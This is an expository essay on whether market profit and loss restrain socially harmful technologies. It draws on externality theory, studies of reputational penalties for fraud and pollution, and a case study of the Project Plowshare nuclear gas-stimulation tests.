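# Whether profit-and-loss incentives in competitive markets restrain the development of socially harmful technologies

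## The question and the economics behind it

A firm that loses money on a product tends to stop making it. Some defenders of free markets argue that competition will therefore end harmful technologies without a ban, because a technology that does more harm than good will usually cost more than people are willing to pay for it. If they are right, governments can leave much of the job of restraining such technologies to the profit motive. Otherwise, some firms will keep making good money from work that leaves the world worse off. The question applies to old products such as petrol additives, and to newer fields such as dangerous biological research and advanced AI.

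A socially harmful technology is one whose total costs, to everyone it affects, exceed its total benefits. Cars kill people and pollute the air, but they also carry many people to work, so the number of deaths alone does not determine whether they are socially harmful. Whether a technology is harmful can depend on its use as well as its design. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that could either free a doctor to spend longer with each patient or let managers assign the doctor five times as many patients, and attributes the outcome to market incentives.

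### Profit, loss and the market's test

Revenue is the money a firm takes in from its customers. Cost is what the firm gives up to earn that revenue, including wages, materials, rent, equipment and whatever the owners' money could have earned elsewhere. The firm makes a profit if its revenue exceeds its cost, and a loss if it falls short. Because economists count the owners' forgone earnings as a cost, a bakery that ends the year a few dollars ahead may still have made a loss in their sense if its owner could have earned more from a bond.

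In a competitive market, many sellers offer much the same thing, none of them can set the price alone, and firms are free to enter or leave. In the textbook account, as in University of Minnesota Libraries Publishing's *Perfect Competition*, profits attract new firms and losses cause existing ones to exit, until no firm wants to enter or leave. Every line of work in such a market therefore faces a profit-and-loss test, meaning that it continues only as long as buyers or investors cover its costs. The test includes investors because a young firm may sell nothing for years and still continue if someone expects profit later and keeps paying its bills.

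This check also covers harm that a firm's counterparties, the customers, suppliers, employees and investors who deal with it by choice, expect to suffer. They can walk away or ask for better terms. Workers want more pay for dangerous jobs, and buyers avoid a heater that they know catches fire. The harm then raises the firm's costs or lowers its sales, so it counts in the test. People who have no dealings with the firm cannot respond in these ways.

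### Harm and benefit outside the price

External harm, which economists call a negative externality, is harm that falls on people other than the firm and its counterparties and that the firm does not pay for. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of pollution. The polluter weighs its own costs and sales, while other costs fall on the homeowner near the smokestack, the patient with higher medical bills and the hotel that loses tourists. The total cost to society is larger than the firm's private cost, and the firm produces more than it would if it had to pay the full cost.

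External benefit is the reverse, value that others receive but the firm cannot charge for. Research is the usual example, because other people can build on a discovery for free. Buyers also gain whenever a product is worth more to them than its price. Economists call this gain consumer surplus and normally treat it separately, but it belongs with external benefit when judging whether profit tracks social value, because the firm collects none of it.

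The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its lasting form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He described cases in which one person, while serving a paying customer, incidentally helps or harms third parties, and it is impractical to collect payment for the help or compensation for the harm. His examples include a lamp at a private door that also lights the street, rabbits from a game preserve that overrun the neighbour's land, and a factory in a residential quarter that spoils the surrounding sites. He considered scientific research the most important case of unpaid benefit. He proposed taxing work that does uncompensated harm and subsidising work that provides unpaid benefits.

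Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that the parties might settle the matter themselves. Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the third steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the rancher forgoes that money by refusing. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it is worth the $3 on top of its other costs, so the herd ends up the same size. Coase also pointed out that sparing the farmer hurts the rancher, so external harm is not always worth stopping.

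Such bargains do happen. Bryan Caplan's encyclopedia entry on externalities for Econlib, an online economics library, recounts a 1973 study by Steven Cheung, who found beekeepers and apple growers writing detailed contracts over benefits that an earlier economist had wanted the state to subsidise. But bargaining works only if the law makes clear who holds which right and transaction costs are low, which in practice means few parties. Helbling adds that neither side can have important information that the other lacks. Coase recognised these limits, and thought government regulation particularly likely to do better than private dealing in cases like factory smoke, which affects a vast number of people. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, argues that Coase did not set out to offer a theorem or regard costless bargaining as the article's central insight, and used it mainly to expose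 an equally unrealistic assumption in the tradition that followed Pigou. Coase's work is therefore weak support for the view that markets will resolve external harm by themselves, especially when a technology is new and endangers millions of people who have not heard of it.

A negative-sum race is a contest in which the rivals' combined efforts leave society worse off. An early case, which Pigou noticed in markets with a few large sellers, is advertising whose only purpose is to move customers from one seller to another. Say two firms earn $5 million each. If only one spends $1 million on such advertising, it takes $2 million of its rival's profit and ends up with $6 million against $3 million. If both spend $1 million, the customers stay where they were and each firm earns $4 million. Each firm earns more by advertising whatever the other does, so both advertise, and the $2 million they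 spend produces nothing. Both firms still make a profit, so the profit-and-loss test does not stop them.

### Four kinds of work

Profit is one question and social value is another, which gives four possibilities.

| | Beneficial on balance | Harmful on balance |
|---|---|---|
| **Profitable** | A bakery whose customers like the bread | Spam email |
| **Unprofitable** | A street lamp that lights the way for people who pay nothing | A deafening leaf blower that costs more to make than anyone will pay |

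The profit-and-loss test removes the unprofitable items in the bottom row. These include the leaf blower, as the market's defenders say, but also the street lamp, unless a government or a generous neighbour pays for it. Spam remains because it is profitable despite being harmful. Whether the test removes harmful work in general therefore depends on how often such work is unprofitable.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let *P* be the firm's profit (negative for a loss), *B* the external benefit and *H* the external harm. The social value *S* of the work is then

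*S* = *P* + *B* − *H*.

The test depends only on the sign of *P*, but the work is harmful when *S* is below zero. Suppose a product earns its maker $1 million, gives buyers $3 million of value beyond the price, and does $5 million of damage to strangers. It passes the test, but society is $1 million worse off. If the damage were only $2 million and nothing else changed, society would be $2 million better off. A profitable technology is harmful only when *H* is larger than the sum of *P* and *B*, so harm that exceeds the firm's profit is not enough on its own to put it in the top right-hand cell.

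Spam is a clear example of a socially harmful technology. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 of cost for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher because the cost estimate covers only the United States. For spam to be beneficial overall, its customers would have to get nearly $20 billion of value from $200 million of purchases.

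*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in American business since the Second World War have captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. For each dollar the innovator keeps, others get about $44. If a particular technology matched that average, its external harm would have to exceed some 45 times the innovator's profit before it became harmful on balance. This is probably the best general reason to expect that profitable new technologies are mostly good. But if profit is such a small share of social value, many technologies that fail the profit-and-loss test would have been worth having. And because the estimate is an average, individual products like spam can still be harmful on balance.

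Pollution is the harm that economists have measured most thoroughly. In *What might disclosure rules reveal about corporate carbon damages?*, Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2025) priced the direct greenhouse gas emissions of roughly 15,000 listed companies at $190 a ton. Most of the emissions were estimated because few companies report them. The damage averaged about 44 percent of operating profit, but a minority of heavy emitters raise that average, and many firms in the middle do much less damage. The Hill's *Worst corporate polluters hide in regulatory darkness, study finds* puts the damage at around seven times annual profit for power companies that depend on fossil fuels, citing research that Greenstone co-wrote.

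A number like seven means that these firms' accounts leave out a very large cost. It does not mean that the world would be better off without the electricity, because people would pay far more than the going price rather than go without it. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus compared each industry's air-pollution damage with its value added, which is its sales less what it buys from other firms. For coal-fired power, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times value added, depending on the assumptions about health and climate. Damage also exceeded value added in several smaller industries, such as stone quarrying and waste burning. They warn against concluding that these industries should close. If the firms had to pay for the damage, pollution would decline, output would in most cases fall, and prices would rise. So a technology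 can be worth having even when the market produces too much of it. As long as someone else bears the cost, the profit-and-loss test neither corrects that excess nor stops technologies that do more harm than good.

Economists mostly accept the concept of external harm but disagree about how often it is large enough to matter, and they cannot settle that disagreement with the algebra. According to Caplan on Econlib, defenders of free markets usually hold that externalities are manageably small, while critics see them nearly everywhere.

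### Three claims that people run together

"Markets restrain harmful technology" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often does duty for another.

The least demanding claim is that markets ever end harmful lines of work. Testing it requires finding harmful lines of work that ended and determining why. A product may disappear because it lost money, because a government banned it, or because a cheaper replacement happened to be cleaner. Only the first and third cases support the claim, and the third depends partly on luck.

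A stronger claim is that markets end harmful work in time to prevent the damage. A firm can do harm for thirty years and then go bankrupt, and someone who looks only at the bankruptcy will think the system worked. Timing matters far more when harm is irreversible or sudden than it does for a bad restaurant, because a loss that follows a disaster restrains a firm only if the firm and its investors foresaw the loss and held back. They sometimes do, since investors have a financial reason to look ahead, but they look ahead to their own losses, which by definition exclude external harm.

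The third claim is that markets, whatever their faults, drop harmful work more reliably than governments or grant-funded science do. This can be true even if markets drop harmful work too late, as long as governments and grant-makers drop it even later or never. One reason, from Coase, is that a firm faces competitors who might do the same job for less, whereas a government can avoid the market altogether and regulates under political pressure with no competitive check. Caplan adds that voters and legislators create externalities too, as when a member of Congress wins money for one district at the expense of all the others.

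March (2021), of a public choice research centre at North Dakota State University, applies the argument to science. Government paid for nearly half of basic research as of 2013, and March argues that this money shields much of the work from scrutiny and produces too much "haphazard and potentially harmful" science. The examples are the lobotomy, official advice to eat a high-carbohydrate diet, and gain-of-function experiments, which alter pathogens in ways that may make them more dangerous. The mechanism is plausible, because grants can sustain unprofitable work whether it is socially useful or harmful. But three bad cases and a funding share do not establish overinvestment. To show that, March would have to compare public funding with private funding in the same fields and account for useful research that, as Pigou saw, no firm could have charged for. Coase thought economists generally overrated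 regulation, but he held that this belief could not show where to draw the line between market and state. He thought that required detailed study of how each handles actual cases.

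## How losses lead firms to abandon a line of work

Suppose a deafening leaf blower costs $400 to make and no buyer will pay more than $300. The maker can charge $300 and lose $100 on every sale, or charge $400 and sell none. Sensible managers drop the product. If they keep making it out of attachment, the firm's savings run down, its suppliers start asking for cash in advance, and its bank declines to renew the loan. Eventually the creditors sell the workshop, and the mechanics go to work on something people will pay for. The neighbours get a quieter street, although nobody who made these decisions had to consider them. Much of the argument's appeal is that no official had to identify the harm or win a vote to ban it.

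Ludwig von Mises, an economist of the Austrian school, argued in *Profit and Loss* (1951) that losses take capital away from entrepreneurs who misjudge what buyers want, while profits give more capital to those who judge well. An entrepreneur has to buy labour and materials before knowing what the product will sell for, and one who overestimates the price pays too much for them and loses money. Mises compared this process to a daily election in which buyers decide who should control production.

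### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that losses eliminate firms even if their owners, unlike Mises's entrepreneurs, are not trying to make money. In his example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the cars on that road are still moving. Those drivers were lucky, though an onlooker might credit them with foresight. In the same way, firms that cover their costs survive and "those who suffer losses disappear".

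Alchian also warned against inferring too much from a firm's survival. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise owe much of its survival to chance, so its age is poor evidence that its products are worth having.

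Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, describe Alchian's market as one that "adopts" the firms that best fit their environment. A firm's environment is the prices and costs it faces. Alchian's example was a rise in wages. Even if no employer changes its workforce in response, firms that already use less labour will have lower costs than the others, and more of them will survive. By the same reasoning, a tax on smoke would make an industry cleaner even if none of its managers cared about smoke. Without the tax, a firm that pays for filters out of conscience has higher costs than its rivals, and competition tends to drive it out of business. A firm with a comfortable margin can still afford the filters, because Alchian's condition for survival is a positive profit, not the largest possible one.

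### Programmes without customers

Mises wrote that non-profit organisations, by contrast, can "defy the wishes of the public" for as long as their money lasts. Government services such as policing have no market price, so nobody can compare their cost with what buyers would have paid. Mises accepted that these services were indispensable, and thought that only a budget with detailed spending instructions kept officials in check. A state programme or a grant-funded field can therefore continue for as long as its funder wishes.

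Private firms can also avoid the test of profit and loss if the state is their customer. Mises complained about wartime contracts that paid suppliers their costs plus a percentage, so a supplier that wasted money earned more. The comparison is therefore between work that depends on willing buyers and work that does not, and many projects combine the two.

### Project Plowshare

Project Plowshare, an American programme to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, was such a mixture. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also built the country's nuclear weapons, ran the programme. It announced Plowshare in 1958, with ideas that included blasting harbours in Alaska and extracting oil from tar sands. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the programme conducted 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973. Only three of the tests involved gas companies, and these aimed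 to release natural gas from rock too dense for it to flow through.

The method was to lower a nuclear explosive down a well and set it off thousands of feet underground. The blast opened a cavity and the roof fell in, leaving a tall chimney of broken rock with cracks running outward. Gas could then drain into a fractured zone several hundred feet wide instead of a pipe a few inches across. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in 1974. The table uses figures from GAO's *Progress and Problems in Developing Nuclear and Other Experimental Techniques*.

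| Test | Total cost | Companies' share | Gas forecast before the blast (billion cubic feet) | Estimate after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico, 1967 | $5.7 million | 40% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Rulison, Colorado, 1969 | $8 million | 80% | 1.7 to 7.1 | 2 to 6 |
| Rio Blanco, Colorado, 1973 | $8.4 million | 85% | 20 to 25 | None yet; only the top one of three chimneys was producing |

The AEC estimated that it had spent $33.7 million on gas stimulation in the fiscal years 1964 to 1973, and that companies had spent about $46 million, a third of it on their own permanent staff. By these estimates, private firms paid nearly 60 percent of the total, and their share of each test grew. Companies were therefore willing to invest in Plowshare, but they had government help. The costs of the three tests leave out the nuclear material and the salaries of federal employees, and the companies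 did not have to pay for inventing the bomb.

The gas was worth far less than these sums. At 23 cents per thousand cubic feet, roughly the wellhead price of conventional gas from the region, Gasbuggy's 900 million cubic feet would have brought in about $200,000. The Department of Energy puts total investment in nuclear gas stimulation at about $82 million by 1974, and 25 years of production could have recovered 15 to 40 percent of that, or $12 million to $33 million.

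Those figures compare a research bill with the output of a few experimental wells, and research often loses money on that basis. The companies cared about whether the next thousand wells would be profitable, which was less clear. A task force of government officials, gas companies and academics estimated the price at which gas from Colorado's Piceance Basin would give investors a 15 percent return in 1980. For nuclear stimulation, the price was 45 to 93 cents per thousand cubic feet, plus about 10 cents for cooling the gas and disposing of radioactive water. For large-scale hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with pressurised fluid, it was 38 to 72 cents. Both looked competitive with alternatives such as synthetic gas made from coal. But the nuclear estimate assumed that engineers could set off several explosives one after another in the same well, which nobody had yet learned to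 do.

The cost of the gas also depended on the price of the explosives, which made up about half the investment. The AEC's last published estimate, from 1964, was $450,000 for a 100-kiloton device, and there was no market price to check it against. When GAO raised the assumed price from $250,000 to $650,000 for another of the basins, the estimated cost of the gas rose from 51 cents to 81 cents. Mises's objection to government programmes applied here to private investors too, because without a market price for their most expensive input they could not work out whether the business would be profitable.

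The companies lost interest gradually. Engineers began testing the Rio Blanco well on 14 November 1973 and stopped six days later to change equipment and study a rapid fall in pressure. An official at one gas company called the results disappointing and told GAO that the company would not seek permission to sell gas from Rulison until commercial development looked imminent. The partners in Rio Blanco did not expect to find much more money for it. The company behind the planned Wagon Wheel test in Wyoming, however, had wanted to set off five 100-kiloton explosives in late 1973, but the AEC had not decided whether to ask for funds.

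The gas companies were responding to a forecast of losses, before households or anyone else could buy the gas or turn it down. The gas contained what the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* calls an undesirably high concentration of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the AEC would have had to change its regulations before anyone could distribute it. Only the AEC could legally test nuclear explosives, and Congress would have had to amend the law to let it sell detonations to gas companies. Bills to do so failed in 1968, 1969 and 1972.

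The government ended Plowshare on 30 June 1975, seventeen years after announcing it and two years after the last blast. In March 1974 the AEC's chairman still maintained that nuclear stimulation held promise. The government also persisted with nuclear excavation, which had no industrial partners in its nuclear tests. In 1970 a presidential commission advised against relying on nuclear excavation for a new canal across Central America but recommended that the country keep developing it. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, a Livermore review, concluded that any peaceful application would need more research to prove it. The government spent $33.7 million on nuclear stimulation. It spent nothing on large-scale hydraulic fracturing before the 1974 fiscal year, although private firms were already developing that method.

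These facts support the comparative claim, but the state also considered cost. In 1969, planners dropped a joint scheme with Australia to dig a harbour with nuclear explosives because the economic case was too weak. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges*, the AEC also said it would go beyond Rio Blanco only if the test succeeded and industry still wanted to pay most of the costs. The AEC was using the companies' willingness to pay to judge whether its own programme was worth continuing. The Soviet Union, which had no private investors, carried out 124 tests in its equivalent programme.

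Historians and activists disagree about how much public opposition mattered. *A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado* says environmental activism forced the cancellation. The Department of Energy cites economic and environmental concerns and a lack of public and congressional support. In November 1974 Colorado voters approved a constitutional amendment requiring a statewide vote before any nuclear detonation, by 399,818 to 291,284 (Ballotpedia, *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative (1974)*). By then the Rio Blanco well had already disappointed its backers and Wagon Wheel was in doubt, so cost was probably enough to make the companies hesitate. But the energy crisis was making expensive gas easier to sell, and McFarland, in *When Fracking Went Nuclear*, finds it significant that opponents could help stop the programme at that moment. Without them, rising prices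 might well have brought the companies back, although hydraulic fracturing would still have been a cheaper option.

### Harm to people who are not buyers

If the gas had been cheap enough, the profit-and-loss test would not have stopped the programme from growing. The task force calculated that recovering 40 to 50 percent of the gas in three Rocky Mountain basins would take 29,680 explosives of 100 kilotons each over 35 to 65 years, or more than one a day. For Rio Blanco alone, the AEC evacuated everyone within about 7.5 miles and emptied eight mines up to 53 miles away. It paid people for the disruption and settled claims for cracked buildings, but that policy was for only three experiments.

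A full programme might not have been harmful on balance. The AEC's laboratories estimated that burning the gas, after it was diluted with ordinary gas, would expose people to less than 1 percent of the radiation they already received from natural sources. But the agency's own advisory committee judged the risks of some 30,000 explosions "certainly larger" than those of the weapons tests, a few of which had leaked. The price of gas in Los Angeles could not have settled the question. A loss shows that buyers value a product at less than it costs to make, but it does not show how the product affects people who do not buy it, such as a rancher in western Colorado.

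Protecting outsiders can also increase a project's losses. During the first two tests, the operators burned off gas at the wellhead, which released its radioactivity into the air in amounts that the AEC considered harmless. The AEC found that the alternatives to burning it studied for Rio Blanco would have more than doubled the cost of the experiment. An investor guided strictly by profit and loss would have burned the gas. Coloradans who objected used lawsuits and the ballot because they were not customers and could not withhold purchases.

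### Losses that arrive late, and losses that investors cover

Mises acknowledged that buyers judge by experience, so they can only judge what has already happened. Gasbuggy's backers had to set off the bomb before they learned that they would get only a quarter of the gas they had forecast. Alchian observed that firms copy methods that have visibly succeeded. Presumably they also avoid those that have visibly failed, so one firm's loss can spare others the same mistake, but it cannot undo the first one. Half a century after the companies stopped paying for experiments, the Department of Energy still monitors both Colorado sites and will do so in "perpetuity", according to Aspen Journalism's *The Western Slope's nuclear fracking legacy*.

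A firm can also keep operating long after it starts losing money. Suppose a factory owes $10 million a year on its buildings and equipment whether it runs or not, and spends another $6 million a year on wages and fuel when it runs. If it sells $8 million of goods a year, it loses $8 million by running and $10 million by closing, so the owner keeps it open until the equipment wears out. Even bankruptcy may not end the work, because a new owner who buys the factory cheaply from the creditors does not owe the $10 million a year and can make a profit from the same product while emitting the same smoke.

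Investors can fund losses for much longer if they expect a large enough reward. Suppose a project loses $100 million a year for five years and then has a 10 percent chance of earning $10 billion. Ignoring interest, the expected reward is $1 billion against $500 million in losses, so the project is worth backing even though it will probably fail. Many useful drugs and machines began this way. But the losses don't stop the project during those five years, even if it harms outsiders. Several AI companies have raised money on these terms, and rivals may keep spending for fear that another firm will win the reward.

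Foresight can also lead firms to withdraw early. Plowshare's gas companies began to withdraw before the first sale, which spared the public whatever harm a full programme would have done. But they would have had reason to stay if the Rio Blanco well had produced as much gas as the AEC predicted, even though the explosions and the people living nearby would have been the same.

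## What customers and reputation punish

A firm's customers, employees, suppliers and lenders can withhold something it needs, which the rancher in western Colorado could not do to the gas companies. Suppose a firm sells 100,000 heaters a year at $200 each, and newspapers report that some of them catch fire. If buyers will now pay only $180, the firm loses $2 million a year before any court has heard a case. Its bank may also charge more interest, and good engineers may demand higher pay to join a company with a bad name. Economists use the term reputational penalty for the drop in the value of a firm's future business when the people and companies it deals with demand better terms or leave.

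Suppose the heaters are safe and work as well as before, but the factory pours solvent into a river. Customers who live elsewhere have no selfish reason to pay less. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the similar example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The victims are fishermen downstream, who cannot boycott a firm they never bought from. By this reasoning, a firm's reputation should suffer when it harms people it does business with, but suffer little when it harms others. Jonathan Karpoff, a finance professor, concluded in a 2012 survey of the research that this is mostly what happens.

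The 1999 paper lists several reasons to expect exceptions. A waste company with a record of violations may struggle to find a site for its next incinerator. Buyers who learn that a firm falsified its emissions data may question the quality of its products. Some customers and employees also care about the river for its own sake. Researchers have mostly used share prices to try to determine whether the combined effect is large.

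### Measuring a reputation

A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn in future, so the drop when bad news appears is an estimate of what the news will cost. Researchers first remove the part of the movement that has nothing to do with the news. They work out how the share usually moves with the market and subtract that from what it did on the day:

*abnormal return* = *R* − (*α* + *βM*),

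where *R* is the return on the share, *M* is the return on the market, and *α* and *β* come from the share's behaviour over the preceding months. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2, a share should rise 0.6 percent on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent. If it falls 1 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.6 percent. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $16 million.

The next step is to subtract what the firm must pay because of the law, such as fines, compensation and clean-up costs. If those come to $6 million, the remaining $10 million is the estimate of lost reputation.

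This remainder can be too low or too high. If investors heard rumours earlier, part of the drop has already happened and the estimate is too low. If the firm was making money from the offence and now has to stop, the estimate is too high because it includes that lost profit as lost reputation. The method also measures what investors expect customers to do, which may differ from what customers do.

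The 1999 paper cites earlier work by Karpoff and John Lott, who found that lost reputation made up more than 90 percent of the penalty that firms bore for defrauding private parties. Its examples include Sears, which lost money after the discovery of systematic fraud at some of its car repair centres, and Beech-Nut, whose customers could stop buying its apple juice for infants as soon as they learned it was coloured sugar water.

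Investors react in much the same way when a company deceives them about its accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American firms that regulators had pursued for misreporting. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its market value, shareholders lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the truth came out. Expected legal penalties explained 36 cents of the extra loss, and lost reputation explained $2.71, about 7.5 times as much. A lender who no longer trusts a firm's accounts charges more for the next loan, whether or not a regulator thinks the offence was serious.

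### Pollution

The main study of external harm used the same method but got a very different result, finding little or no reputational penalty. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, collected 478 cases from 1980 to 2000 in which the press reported that a listed company had broken environmental law or been accused of doing so. They compared abnormal returns over two days around the first report with legal penalties, which they could establish for 148 cases. Market losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, so the penalties accounted for all or nearly all of the losses.

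According to a digest of the paper by the asset manager Mirova, first reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69 percent on average, and reports of formal charges cut them by 1.58 percent. The average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and compliance or clean-up cost an average of $93.6 million. In the cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26 percent of the firm's market value and the share-price loss only 0.62 percent, so the firms apparently lost less in market value than they had to pay.

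Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because some of the cases first reached the press when the firm settled, and investors may have known about the trouble long before. Without those cases, lost reputation accounts for about 20.5 percent of the share-price loss, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A reputational penalty of that size may well exist, but it would be a small fraction of what firms suffer for fraud. Share prices also fell further when the eventual fine was larger, while the type of environmental harm made no clear difference, as one would expect if investors were mostly forecasting the fine.

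The averages make the legal penalties look heavier than most of them were. In the 1999 paper, which covered 283 violations from the first twelve years, the average fine or damage award was $9.43 million but the median was only $600,000. Clean-up costs averaged about $60 million, with a median of $8 million. A few disasters therefore account for much of the total. The cases included a chemical company that gave regulators false data about a river and a ruptured tank that spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma.

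Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis. On the original data, they confirmed that share prices fell and that there was no significant reputational penalty. On more recent cases, share prices fell less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average. Fines had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' value. One of the three also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent, but the newer cases do answer the complaint that the first sample ended before most investors paid attention to the environment.

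Jacob Brady drew a more hopeful conclusion in a student thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2018). Brady suggested that share prices fell less in later years because investors already watched firms' environmental records and were less surprised by new violations. If so, firms with bad records might be penalized gradually, through a lower share price over many years, which a two-day window would miss. Brady offers this as a long-term possibility, and it can't be tested with either sample.

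Flammer (2013), often cited on the other side, studied environmental news about American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices rose on reports of eco-friendly initiatives and fell on reports of harmful behaviour. The fall also grew over time, which is hard to reconcile with the replication. But Karpoff and his colleagues also found a fall, and attributed it to fines and clean-up bills. Showing that customers punish polluters requires subtracting these legal costs, and the growing reaction that Flammer found could reflect stricter laws as well as less tolerant customers.

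These studies also leave out legal pollution. Every case in the samples involved an actual or alleged violation, so investors had a penalty to forecast. A power station that emits carbon dioxide within its permits never enters the data, however much damage it does. If polluters' share prices fall mainly because investors expect legal penalties, the threat of a fall gives firms little reason to avoid harm that no law yet covers, and new technologies often cause such harm.

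Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases that companies issued before and after serious violations such as oil spills and lost labour lawsuits. Companies did more to improve their image after a violation, but these actions typically didn't benefit the people they had harmed. Companies aimed them at consumers whatever the violation had been, which makes sense for a firm that wants to keep its customers.

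### British financial firms

Comparing fraud with pollution has a weakness, because the two differ in industry, regulator and kind of evidence as well as in who suffers. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a closer comparison in Britain. Until about 2011, British financial regulators usually kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Because shareholders also almost never brought private lawsuits, investors did not have to guess at later penalties.

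The regulators announced 341 cases between 2001 and early 2011. Armour and his colleagues kept those that concerned listed companies and dropped any in which the news had leaked, the compensation was uncertain or other news interfered, which left 40. In 26, the firm had wronged customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable mortgage investments. In the other 14, the firm had harmed outsiders, for instance when a bank neglected its checks against money laundering or traded in a way that moved another company's share price.

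| Average, as a share of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left over for reputation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Neither of the gains in the last column is statistically different from zero. Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were roughly nine times the fines. Armour and colleagues also checked whether these losses were just the profit firms would give up by stopping the offence. If so, offences that clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, should have led to bigger losses than offences that did not, such as slow handling of customers' orders. They found no significant difference.

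Fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions properly. Investors may have reacted little to those because they looked like paperwork errors, not because the victims were strangers to the firm. Regulators apparently did not see the offences as trivial, since the fines were larger relative to the firm than in the cases with harmed customers. Still, a late transaction report has no identifiable victims, unlike a mis-sold mortgage. The gap between the groups also shrinks from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 when the analysis controls for firm size, industry, payment size and whether the announcement came after the 2007 financial crisis began, though it remains statistically significant and in the same direction as the American results. The study also cites a larger survey of corporate lawsuits, by Haslem, Hutton and Smith, that found smaller reputational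 losses than earlier research had, perhaps because it included many less serious cases.

In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. They draw on the economics of crime, in which a penalty deters the right amount of harm if its expected total equals the social cost. If a firm causes $10 million of harm and loses $7 million of business as customers leave, a $3 million fine makes up the difference. If the victims are outsiders and no customers leave, the fine has to be the full $10 million.

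Even the large penalties are small relative to the firm's value, so they restrain how a firm conducts a line of business without ending it. A bank that loses 2.6 percent of its market value has a reason to sell mortgages honestly, but it stays in business and usually keeps selling them.

### Buyers who pay to spare strangers

The share-price studies show little sign that customers punish pollution, but they do not show whether customers don't care or don't know about it. In a laboratory, researchers can rule out ignorance by telling buyers about the harm. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a small product market with real money at stake. Sellers chose between a cheap production method that took money from a third participant outside the trade and a more expensive method that spared that person. They then posted prices, and buyers decided which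 product to buy, if any. In an earlier version of the paper, the harmless product eliminates the damage, so a buyer can avoid hurting the bystander by paying more.

In the Swiss sessions, many sellers and buyers chose the product that spared the bystander, which sold at a premium, whereas purely self-interested traders would all have chosen the cheap, harmful one. This preference generally persisted when the market changed, including when sellers faced more competition and when buyers had less information. As with ordinary goods, people bought less of the responsible product when it cost more. The harmful product was much more common when the team ran the experiment in China, although participants in the two countries showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people were less considerate as buyers than when they made a comparable choice on their own.

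In *Social responsibility in market interaction*, Irlenbusch and Saxler discuss possible reasons for this. A trade needs at least two people, so each can feel that the other shares the blame. Traders also see what others are doing, and a market draws attention to money. The market for cheap clothing, for example, has all three features.

A harmful product can stay profitable even when some buyers will pay more for a clean alternative. Suppose 1,000 people each want a kettle, which costs $20 to make dirtily and $23 to make cleanly, and 400 of them will pay the extra $3. In a competitive market, those 400 buy clean kettles and the other 600 buy dirty ones. The harm falls by 40 percent without regulation, which is a worthwhile reduction. But the dirty factory remains profitable and will keep operating, unless its fixed costs are too large for 600 customers to cover.

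Laboratory buyers also know more about the harm than shoppers usually do. The experimenter tells them that production harms someone, and the harm is certain and limited to one bystander. People buying non-stick pans had no comparable way to learn what DuPont released when it made the coating. Outside the laboratory, a firm that harms strangers has an incentive not to disclose it, and an honest rival has to convince buyers that the harm exists and that its own product avoids it. The results are therefore better evidence that people would pay to avoid harming strangers if they knew about the harm than that they already do so.

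Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether competition itself weakens this concern. Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and Moral Behavior*, tried to settle the question by asking many research teams to each design a test. They randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs and ran them online with 18,123 participants. Across the experiments, competition made people behave slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would be impossible to see in one person and hard to detect in a small study.

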